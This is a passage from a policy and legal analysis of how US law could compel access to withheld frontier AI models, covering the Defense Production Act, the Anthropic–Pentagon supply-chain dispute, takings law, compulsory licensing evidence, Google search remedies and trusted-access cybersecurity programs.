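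Section 1498 amounts to a compulsory licence for the government's own purposes, but it doesn't force anyone to disclose a secret. That hardly matters for patents, because a patent has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. But an agency can't use secret weights without a copy, and section 1498 gives it no way to demand one.

Section 1498 might help an agency that already had a copy of a model's weights, perhaps for safety testing. If copyright covers weights, which is unsettled, the developer could not use its copyright to stop the agency from using the model for other purposes. The developer could still seek payment for the loss of a trade secret, which section 1498 doesn't cover. The section would not protect a competitor that used the weights in its own commercial product, because the competitor would not be acting for the government.

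### The Defense Production Act

Title II of the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 originally let the President requisition property, but that power lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). Any outright power to take a model for national defence would have come from that title. The three remaining titles cover government orders (Title I), financial support for industry (Title III) and general matters, including the collection of information (Title VII).

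The Defense Production Act is in force as of late November 2026, but most of it is due to expire on 11 December. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two lapses in the last 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving the date to 11 December (*Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and President Trump signed the resulting funding law on 2 September (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). He invoked the Act to support oil production on 22 October, after the 30 September deadline had passed (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

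If the Act lapses again, companies will still have to carry out priority orders the government placed before the lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will consider anything from a full-year funding package to another short extension.

The Act contains three powers that might apply to an AI model:

- **Priority orders.** If the President considers a contract necessary for national defence, he can make any company capable of performing it accept it and put it ahead of other work. Presidents have delegated this power to several departments, including Defense. The company gets paid, though it can't charge the government more than it charges for comparable orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.
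- **Allocation.** The President can direct who receives materials, services and facilities. In a shortage of AI chips, for example, he could reserve data-centre capacity for defence projects.
- **Information.** The President can demand reports, subpoena records and inspect property in order to administer the Act or study the country's industrial base. The government owes nothing for the information and normally has to keep it confidential.

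The President can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market and requires less for an ordinary priority order.

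The modernization bill would renew the Act until 2031 but limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also cap control of the civilian market at one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. The emergency requirement may not restrain a president much, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

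President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act's information power to make companies tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Because the duty began with development, it covered models that a company never meant to release. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Another president could restore it while the Act is in force, though critics doubted that a law about defence production could support permanent oversight of AI.

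Officials might argue that they may inspect weights as a record or a piece of property, but inspecting a model is different from using it. If an agency demanded a copy under the information power and then ran it as its own, the developer could fairly say that the agency had used a subpoena to requisition the model.

### Unsold models and usage limits

Title I applies to "any person" the President finds capable of performing an order. The government could argue that this covers a withheld model, since a developer that runs a model for its own staff is capable of running it for the Pentagon.

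Under Commerce Department regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. It may also reject an order for an item it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A model kept for internal use fits the second exception almost exactly. But the department can direct a supplier to accept an order anyway, and it could rewrite the regulations. The exception is therefore a weak defence against a determined administration, unless a court finds the same limit in the Act itself.

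The government has a partial precedent for ordering a product that a company has never sold. In March 2020, Trump told health officials to use the Defense Production Act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. GM had not sold ventilators before, but it was already preparing to make them with a specialist company, so the order did not test whether the government could force an unwilling manufacturer into a new business.

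According to a Lawfare legal analysis of the Anthropic dispute, a government order for a model without its usage limits could mean that the developer must supply the same model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, or that it must retrain the model to no longer refuse certain tasks.

The first demand has better support, because the product already exists and only the terms would change. The developer would answer that the regulations let it reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. The government could reply that the terms aren't regular if the developer has already relaxed them for official customers. Retraining is harder to justify, because the developer would have to make a different product that it considers dangerous. Joel Dodge, an expert on the Act, says in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*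 that either demand would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA". He adds that no government has used the Act to make a company produce something it thinks unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), which carried the same legal analysis in February, argues that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI. Courts may agree, because in recent years they have required clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great political importance. But judges usually defer to the President on military supplies, so the outcome is hard to predict.

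### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the government nearly tested the Act on an AI developer. The Pentagon had begun using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic that July. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

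In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. The American Security Project also mentions reports that the military used Claude that month in its operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. If Anthropic refused, the government might use the Defense Production Act to get the software, or declare the company a supply-chain risk (Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026)). The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the government needed Claude and the second that Claude was too risky to keep using.

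Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military, not a private company, makes operational decisions, but argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On Friday, 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered that the company be labelled a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) noted at the time that neither had cited any legal authority. Hegseth also allowed a six-month transition, during which Anthropic was to keep supplying the military. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act. As a result, no court has ruled on whether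 it could have worked.

In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, as the Anthropic (2026) appeal brief sets out. That led to cases in two courts:

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Federal supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: the court refuses to pause the designation |
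| Main ruling | August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Lin's ruling stands | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin decided that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

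The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but it left the designation in place and sped up the case instead (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The Pentagon confirmed the designation in June after its own review (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

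In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change the model's design to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. The supply-chain law covers people who sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas read "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how the product works, so Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the law before it did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

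Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It does not cover other federal agencies. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges delayed the effect of their ruling, but they had never suspended the designation.

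Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by then.

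The supply-chain law gives the government leverage only over a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon or its contractors. A developer that had stopped selling altogether would have little to lose from the label. Whichever side wins, nobody else gets more access to Claude, because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use.

### Trade secrets and seizure

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had sued because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could publish some of the safety data the company had submitted on its pesticides and use it when considering competitors' applications.

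The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear guarantee of secrecy | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data that Monsanto marked as a trade secret | A taking if the EPA broke the promise |
| From October 1978 | Limited protection, on terms set out in advance | No taking |

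Weights that are valuable because they are secret would probably count as property under this test. A developer that trained a model before any sharing law existed would have a strong claim to compensation. Congress would owe less, or perhaps nothing, for models that a developer trained after being warned that it might have to share them. But *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a later case about a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, makes such a warning less useful. The Court said that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until the owner gives something up. The effect of a warning may therefore depend on whether courts treat frontier models as dangerous goods or ordinary ones.

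Under *Monsanto*, a company usually can't block a taking if it can sue for payment afterwards, so a developer might have to hand over its model first and argue about the price later. The Court also accepted that helping competitors can be a public use, because Congress had wanted to spare them from repeating expensive research and make it easier for them to enter the market. The government may therefore take a trade secret for the benefit of rivals, as long as a statute authorises it and the owner can get paid.

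A president can't supply that authority himself. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed the seizure. Title II of the Defense Production Act was still in force, but the government had not followed its procedure, which it considered too slow. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurrence that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Since Congress has let Title II lapse, a president who seized a model's weights on his own authority would have an even weaker case than Truman's.

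At least one seizure power remains. Under the Military Selective Service Act, the President can order goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces and, for fair compensation, take over a plant that refuses to produce them. The provision covers "articles or materials" from a "plant, mine, or other facility". Congress was clearly thinking of physical goods, though a court might stretch those words to cover a data centre and the model running on it.

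### Who gets the capability

| Power | What it can order | Payment | Does it reach secret weights? | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March-in (the agency that funded the research) | A patent licence | Reasonable royalty | No | Competitors or other applicants |
| Section 1498 (any agency) | Nothing, but permits use | Reasonable compensation | Only if the government has a copy | The government |
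| DPA priority order (President or delegated department) | Supply ahead of other customers | Contract price | Possibly access to the model; weights are doubtful | Mainly the government |
| DPA allocation (President or delegated department) | Distribution of materials, services and facilities | Normally the price of the goods | Doubtful | The government or private recipients |
| DPA information (President or delegated department) | Reports, records and inspections | None | Information about the model; a copy is doubtful | The government |
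| Seizure of a plant (President) | Control of a facility | Fair compensation | Doubtful | The armed forces |

March-in is the only one of these powers that Congress designed to let a competitor use an invention, and it doesn't cover weights. The powers that might cover a model would mostly give the government access to it. Someone who worries that one company will have too much power might accept that as an improvement, but it can also add the model's capabilities to the powers the government already has. A president who obtained a withheld model under a priority order would have no duty to let Congress, the states or the public use it.

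The Defense Production Act may allow a broader use. "National defense" in the Act includes protecting critical infrastructure. During the baby formula shortage of 2022, the Biden administration used the Act to get ingredients to private manufacturers faster. A president might similarly direct a developer to provide a withheld model's hacking capabilities to the companies that defend hospitals and power grids. The president would have to overcome the exception for products that a company makes only for itself, and could end the arrangement at any time.

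The Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements that might otherwise violate antitrust law, as The Conference Board notes. In June 2026 Trump invoked this provision so that arms manufacturers could work together on shortages (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). AI developers could use the same provision to share withheld models for defensive work, but a developer that wanted to withhold its model could decline to join.

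### The case for a sharing statute

Congress could require a developer to share a withheld model with people outside the government. It has passed similar laws before. Under the Clean Air Act, a federal court can make a patent owner license technology that others need to meet certain pollution standards, if they have no reasonable alternative and the refusal may reduce competition. Pesticide law is more relevant to secret information. The 1978 rules at issue in *Monsanto* gave a company that submitted data on a new active ingredient ten years of exclusive use. For some years after that, a competitor could rely on the data, without necessarily seeing it, if it offered to pay. An arbitrator set the amount if the two companies couldn't agree.

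A statute for AI models could combine these ideas:

1. Developers would report capabilities to an independent agency during training and internal use, as they briefly had to under the 2023 order.
2. The agency could act only if a model was far ahead of anything on sale in an important field and the developer had used it internally for a fixed period, such as six months.
3. The law itself would say who could apply for access, such as competitors, universities and companies that protect critical infrastructure. The President could not reserve the model for his own agencies under this law.
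4. Applicants would pay a fee, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about it quickly.
5. A court could review the order, but the developer would normally have to comply while the case went on.

The case for such a law is that the government now has two poor choices, leaving a powerful model with one company or trying to get the model for itself. A statute could address a company's large lead directly, without the years of litigation that a European competition case would probably take.

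Payment would also be manageable in ordinary cases. Take the earlier illustration, in which a developer earns $700 million a month from exclusive use and could have earned $400 million a month by selling access. Suppose it has a 12-month lead and the order comes after six months. The developer loses $4.2 billion in exclusive profit and gains $2.4 billion in fees, so somebody has to cover a shortfall of $1.8 billion:

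6 × (700 − 400) = $1.8 billion

Taxpayers could pay market value for a model that protects hospitals and power grids. They might object to paying it for a model that had given its owner a permanent lead in AI research, because that model could be worth far more. Congress could reduce the compensation owed by passing the law before anyone trains such a model, because companies that knew the rules in advance get less protection under *Monsanto*.

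As with other kinds of forced access, developers would object that the law discourages investment. They might also move training to another country, or avoid the tests that would show how far ahead they are. Some models that meet the threshold would be dangerous if misused, which is often why the developer withheld them. Letting the agency decline to issue an order on safety grounds would help, but every developer would then claim the exemption.

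These objections are persuasive when a developer's lead is short. If competitors usually catch up within four months, they will have a comparable model before the six-month period ends, and the law would add paperwork without expanding access. The law would be more useful for leads of a year or more, which are rare among released models but might be common among withheld ones. The reporting duty would have to come first, because the agency could not otherwise tell which leads are long.

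## What an access order would hand over and what it would risk

Suppose a court or agency has learned of a withheld model and has the authority to make the developer share it. It still has to decide what the developer must provide. It has roughly four options:

| What the developer provides | What the recipient could do | Price | Checking compliance | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface, on equal terms | Build products and collect outputs, but not see inside the model | List price, or the cost of running the model | Compare the recipient's answers with those staff get | Not at all, if the order covers new versions |
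| Supervised testing | Find out what the model can do | The cost of the tests | Confirm that testers have the same model as staff | With each new version |
| Training data or methods | Train its own model, given enough computing power | Very hard to set | Very hard, since only the developer knows what is missing | Slowly, because a method can help with several generations of models |
| Weights | Run, study and change the model, and remove its safeguards | A lump sum, perhaps a share of the development cost | Easy for the developer, hard for the recipient | When the developer has a better model |

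Only the weights would let a recipient run the model without the developer. With the other kinds of access, an inspector mainly has to watch the developer, which has reasons to provide as little as possible, but after a transfer of weights, the inspector has to watch every recipient, since any of them could misuse the model or let someone steal it.

### Setting a price and checking compliance

A judge setting the price of access can use the list price if the model is on sale, but a withheld model has no list price. The judge could instead charge the recipient what it costs to run the model, perhaps plus a share of the training cost, or make the recipient cover the profit that the developer loses. In the earlier illustration, exclusive use earned $700 million a month. Hardly any competitor could pay that, so an order on those terms would give almost none of them access.

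The prices charged in restricted releases could serve as a benchmark for the price of access under an order. Anthropic planned to charge selected users of Claude Mythos Preview $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after their free credits ran out, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is about three times the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. But a developer that expected an access order would have a reason to set a high price for its restricted release.

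Training methods are harder to price because a buyer can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962.

Compliance is a particular problem with interface access, because a developer could quietly give a competitor worse answers, as Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 did to some users. An inspector could check for this by sending test questions through both the competitor's connection and one that the developer's staff use. The inspector would need about 1,100 questions on each connection to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75% correct, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. That is practical for short questions but expensive for research tasks that take a model days.

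OpenAI has already voluntarily given its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to the American and British testing agencies, CAISI and AISI, for supervised testing. Under an access order, testers would need proof that they had the same model the developer's staff were using. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, would help because the code changes if anyone alters the file. Anthropic (2026) already publishes hashes of its findings about software flaws so that outsiders can check the details when it discloses them later. A developer could also publish hashes of its model weights, but they would not reveal a better model that it had failed to mention.

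Judges usually leave this kind of work to experts. In September 2026, a judge in a case about Google's advertising technology ordered six years of oversight by a compliance monitor and a technical committee, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### Evidence from compulsory patent licences

The best evidence that compulsory licensing helps innovation comes from patents. In 1949 the United States sued the Bell System, the country's telephone monopoly, for shutting competitors out of the market for telecommunications equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell had to license all its existing patents royalty-free, including those unrelated to telecommunications.

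Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. The decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In an earlier version, Watzinger and colleagues (2017) estimated that follow-on innovation rose by 17% and found that young and small companies made most of the difference.

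Bell still bought most of its telephone equipment from its own manufacturing arm, which probably explains why free patents did so little for its direct competitors. Access to a withheld model might similarly help a start-up build a medical product but do little to help it compete with the developer in frontier AI.

After the First World War, the United States used the Trading with the Enemy Act to let American companies use German-owned patents without the owners' consent. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied nearly 130,000 chemical inventions, comparing the change in American invention in fields where companies received licences with the change in fields where they didn't. They estimate that licensing increased American invention by 20%.

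Licensing does not seem to have discouraged German inventors either. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that it was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. They think the true effect may be larger, because the fields with licences had worse prospects to begin with.

These results weaken the objection that forced sharing discourages investment, but they don't refute it. The German companies lost their patents because of a war, and Bell gave free licences only on patents it already had. A law that made developers share every future model could discourage investment much more, because developers would know about it before investing.

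### Published patents and secret know-how

The difficulty with section 1498 applies here too. A licence is enough to use a published patent, but it is useless for secret weights or training methods unless the developer also hands them over.

A court could order an AI developer to hand over its documents, but not what its researchers learned from experience and never wrote down. Published patents can leave out this kind of knowledge too. American companies struggled to make some German dyes from the patents alone, and around 1920 DuPont hired German dye chemists who knew how to make them.

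Europe's *Microsoft* case shows how long a company can resist an access order. Two years after ordering Microsoft to share its Windows information, the Commission fined it another €280.5 million because the documentation was still inadequate. In 2008 the Commission fined it a further €899 million for having charged too much for the information. A court later cut that fine to €860 million.

Weights are secret too, but they are much easier to transfer than know-how because they are files. A competent engineer with the right hardware and software can run them without understanding how the developer trained the model. That makes an order for weights the easiest to enforce and probably the most dangerous.

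### Google's search data

The most important current test of forced sharing is the American case about Google's search engine. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search, largely by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, describes what Google must now give "qualified competitors" under the final judgment of December 2025:

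- **Data.** Google must share its index of websites, along with records of what users search for and how they respond to the results.
- **Syndication.** Competitors can license Google's search results and text advertisements for their own services. In the first year they can use them for at most 40% of their queries, and the limit should fall over the five-year licence.

The falling limit gives competitors a reason to build their own search engines while they rely on Google's. Sharma argues that the remedy can work only if prices reflect Google's costs and the data is recent. But Mehta ordered only a one-time snapshot of the search data, as Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* reports.

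Competitors were still waiting for the data in May 2026. Google had asked Mehta in January to postpone the sharing until after its appeal, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once competitors had them, according to PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to'*. Mehta refused in May because any sharing was still months away. The government must give him 45 days' notice before the sharing starts, and Google can then ask again for a postponement.

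The technical committee that supervises the order still lacked two members in May. On 16 November it told Mehta that Google could safely give its search results to generative AI companies if it blocked "grounding", in which a model bases its answers on search results (Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Both sides have appealed and asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

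European officials designed their July 2026 decision under the Digital Markets Act to stay useful for longer. It requires Google to provide daily records for five years at cost-based prices (Rijo, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, 2026). Google had offered data before, but almost nobody took it up (European Law Blog, *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*). The new rules forbid recipients to identify users, and independent auditors will check compliance. Google has appealed against this order too and wants the court to suspend it in the meantime (Macfarlanes, *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper*, 2026).

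### How long an order stays useful

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading language model. If it had instead sued OpenAI for a copy of GPT-3, and the case had moved at the same speed, competitors might still be waiting for that copy six years later, even though they could now download a far better model for free.

An order for one fixed version of a model is useful only until open-weight models match that version:

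useful life = (gap ÷ open-weight progress per year) − years until the handover

The gap is how far the withheld model leads the best open-weight one when the case begins. The table assumes that open-weight models keep gaining 14 ECI points a year:

| Gap at the start | Months until open-weight models catch up | Useful life if the case takes 6 months | If it takes 2 years | If it takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
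| 8 points | 7 | 1 month | None | None |
| 20 points | 17 | 11 months | None | None |
| 40 points | 34 | 28 months | 10 months | None |

The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points. A 40-point lead would equal nearly three years of frontier progress at the recent rate, and no public evidence shows that any developer has one. If followers slowed down because they could no longer learn from the leaders' new models, an access order would stay useful for longer.

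A court could avoid this problem by ordering access to whatever model the developer's own staff are using. It would then have to supervise the developer for years and decide whether each new model was safe to share.

### When the model is dangerous

A quick decision is risky because the developer may have withheld the model for a good reason. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. In October 2026 the company said that an unreleased research model had built working attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux in laboratory tests. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that no one has independently confirmed the claim. A model might also help someone make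 a biological weapon.

A developer that provides access through an interface can monitor use, block dangerous requests and close accounts. Someone with the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model without anyone else seeing. Each extra recipient also gives thieves another target. If 40 companies held copies and each had a hypothetical, independent 2% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 55%. An appeals court that later reversed the order could end access through an interface, but it could not recover weights that had already reached the internet.

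Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that keeping a capability scarce works only for a while, so strengthening defences is better, and defenders need good models to do that. Anthropic accepts much of this. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best tools.

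The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting it protects little. But Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview was also much better than GPT-5.5 at turning browser flaws into attacks.

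Models on general sale can help defenders a lot too. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. But open-source software often depends on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up with its reports. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the patches.

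Whether wider access makes people safer depends largely on the delay between finding a flaw and installing the fix. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Browsers update themselves within days, so their makers gain a lot from a strong model, but a hospital with old equipment may never install the patch. The argument for resilience is weaker still for biological weapons, since a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even when everything goes well.

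### Trusted-access programs

Anthropic and OpenAI already run programs that give powerful hacking tools to defenders but not the general public. Anthropic chose the first members of its program, Project Glasswing, itself. The program began in April 2026 with 11 launch partners, including large technology companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

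In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a three-tier program, described in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The lowest tier offers defensive tools, and individual researchers can apply for it. The middle tier is open only to organisations and adds simulated attacks that the target has agreed to. The top tier has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the United States government vet its members together.

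OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, was broader early on. In April OpenAI was already expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI also lets security companies build its models into their products after it reviews their applications. In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*).

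By their own count, Glasswing's members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The real total is probably higher, because that figure comes from only 33 organisations. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, Anthropic's own scanning brought the total to about 135,000 flaws, and developers had released over 9,300 patches for them by October.

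Anthropic publishes more detail about its scans of open-source software, which use Mythos Preview and other Claude models. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

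Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list and notes that the developers of the data-transfer tool curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck sells security services, so it has an interest in the subject, but Anthropic's figures also show that repairs are far behind. The program gave defenders some time to fix flaws, but many could not use it.

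In August, Anthropic began offering a narrower kind of access that an agency could copy in an order. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct use. That seems right, because a list of patches is hard to turn into a general hacking tool. However, an attacker could study a patch to find the flaw it fixes in software that nobody has updated.

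An order could also take the choice of recipients away from the developer. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work. In the Google case, Mehta stopped Google in June 2026 from seeing everything that would-be competitors submit to the technical committee, according to Koenig (2026), in *Judge Limits Google's Access To Search Rival's Data*. An independent body for AI should follow a similar rule, so that a developer can't read a competitor's plans just because the competitor has asked for access.

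Defensive access would do little for competition in AI itself. A hospital could use a withheld model to repair its software, but a lagging rival that wanted help with its own AI research would not qualify. The developer could still use the full model for any purpose, including research on its successor.

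## Models reserved for governments

Most remedies for withheld models depend on a government, because courts order access, regulators read the summaries and agencies decide who may use a dangerous model. If the government is the main user of a withheld model, it would have to enforce a remedy against a practice that benefits it.

The National Security Agency (NSA) already has this conflict. It protects American government networks, so it wants software flaws fixed, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it needs some flaws to stay open. In 2017, hackers published EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a Windows flaw the agency had reportedly known about for more than five years. Other attackers then used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An agency with a model that finds thousands of flaws would have to decide whether to get each one fixed or keep it secret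 for its own use.

Competitors could not sue the agency under the Sherman Act either. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service is exempt from antitrust law because it is part of the federal government.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking skills and made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help officials choose those partners. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

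Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

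On 26 June, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, the safer model for the public, stayed off, so the partners regained access to the less restricted model first. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 approved customers, at the administration's request, according to an Associated Press story in The Free Press Journal.

The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. By mid-July, outsiders were comparing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with Kimi K3.

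The restrictions were brief, but they affected internal use as well as sales. The first letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5. Few other measures have limited which of a developer's employees may use its own model.

### The legal basis and the objections

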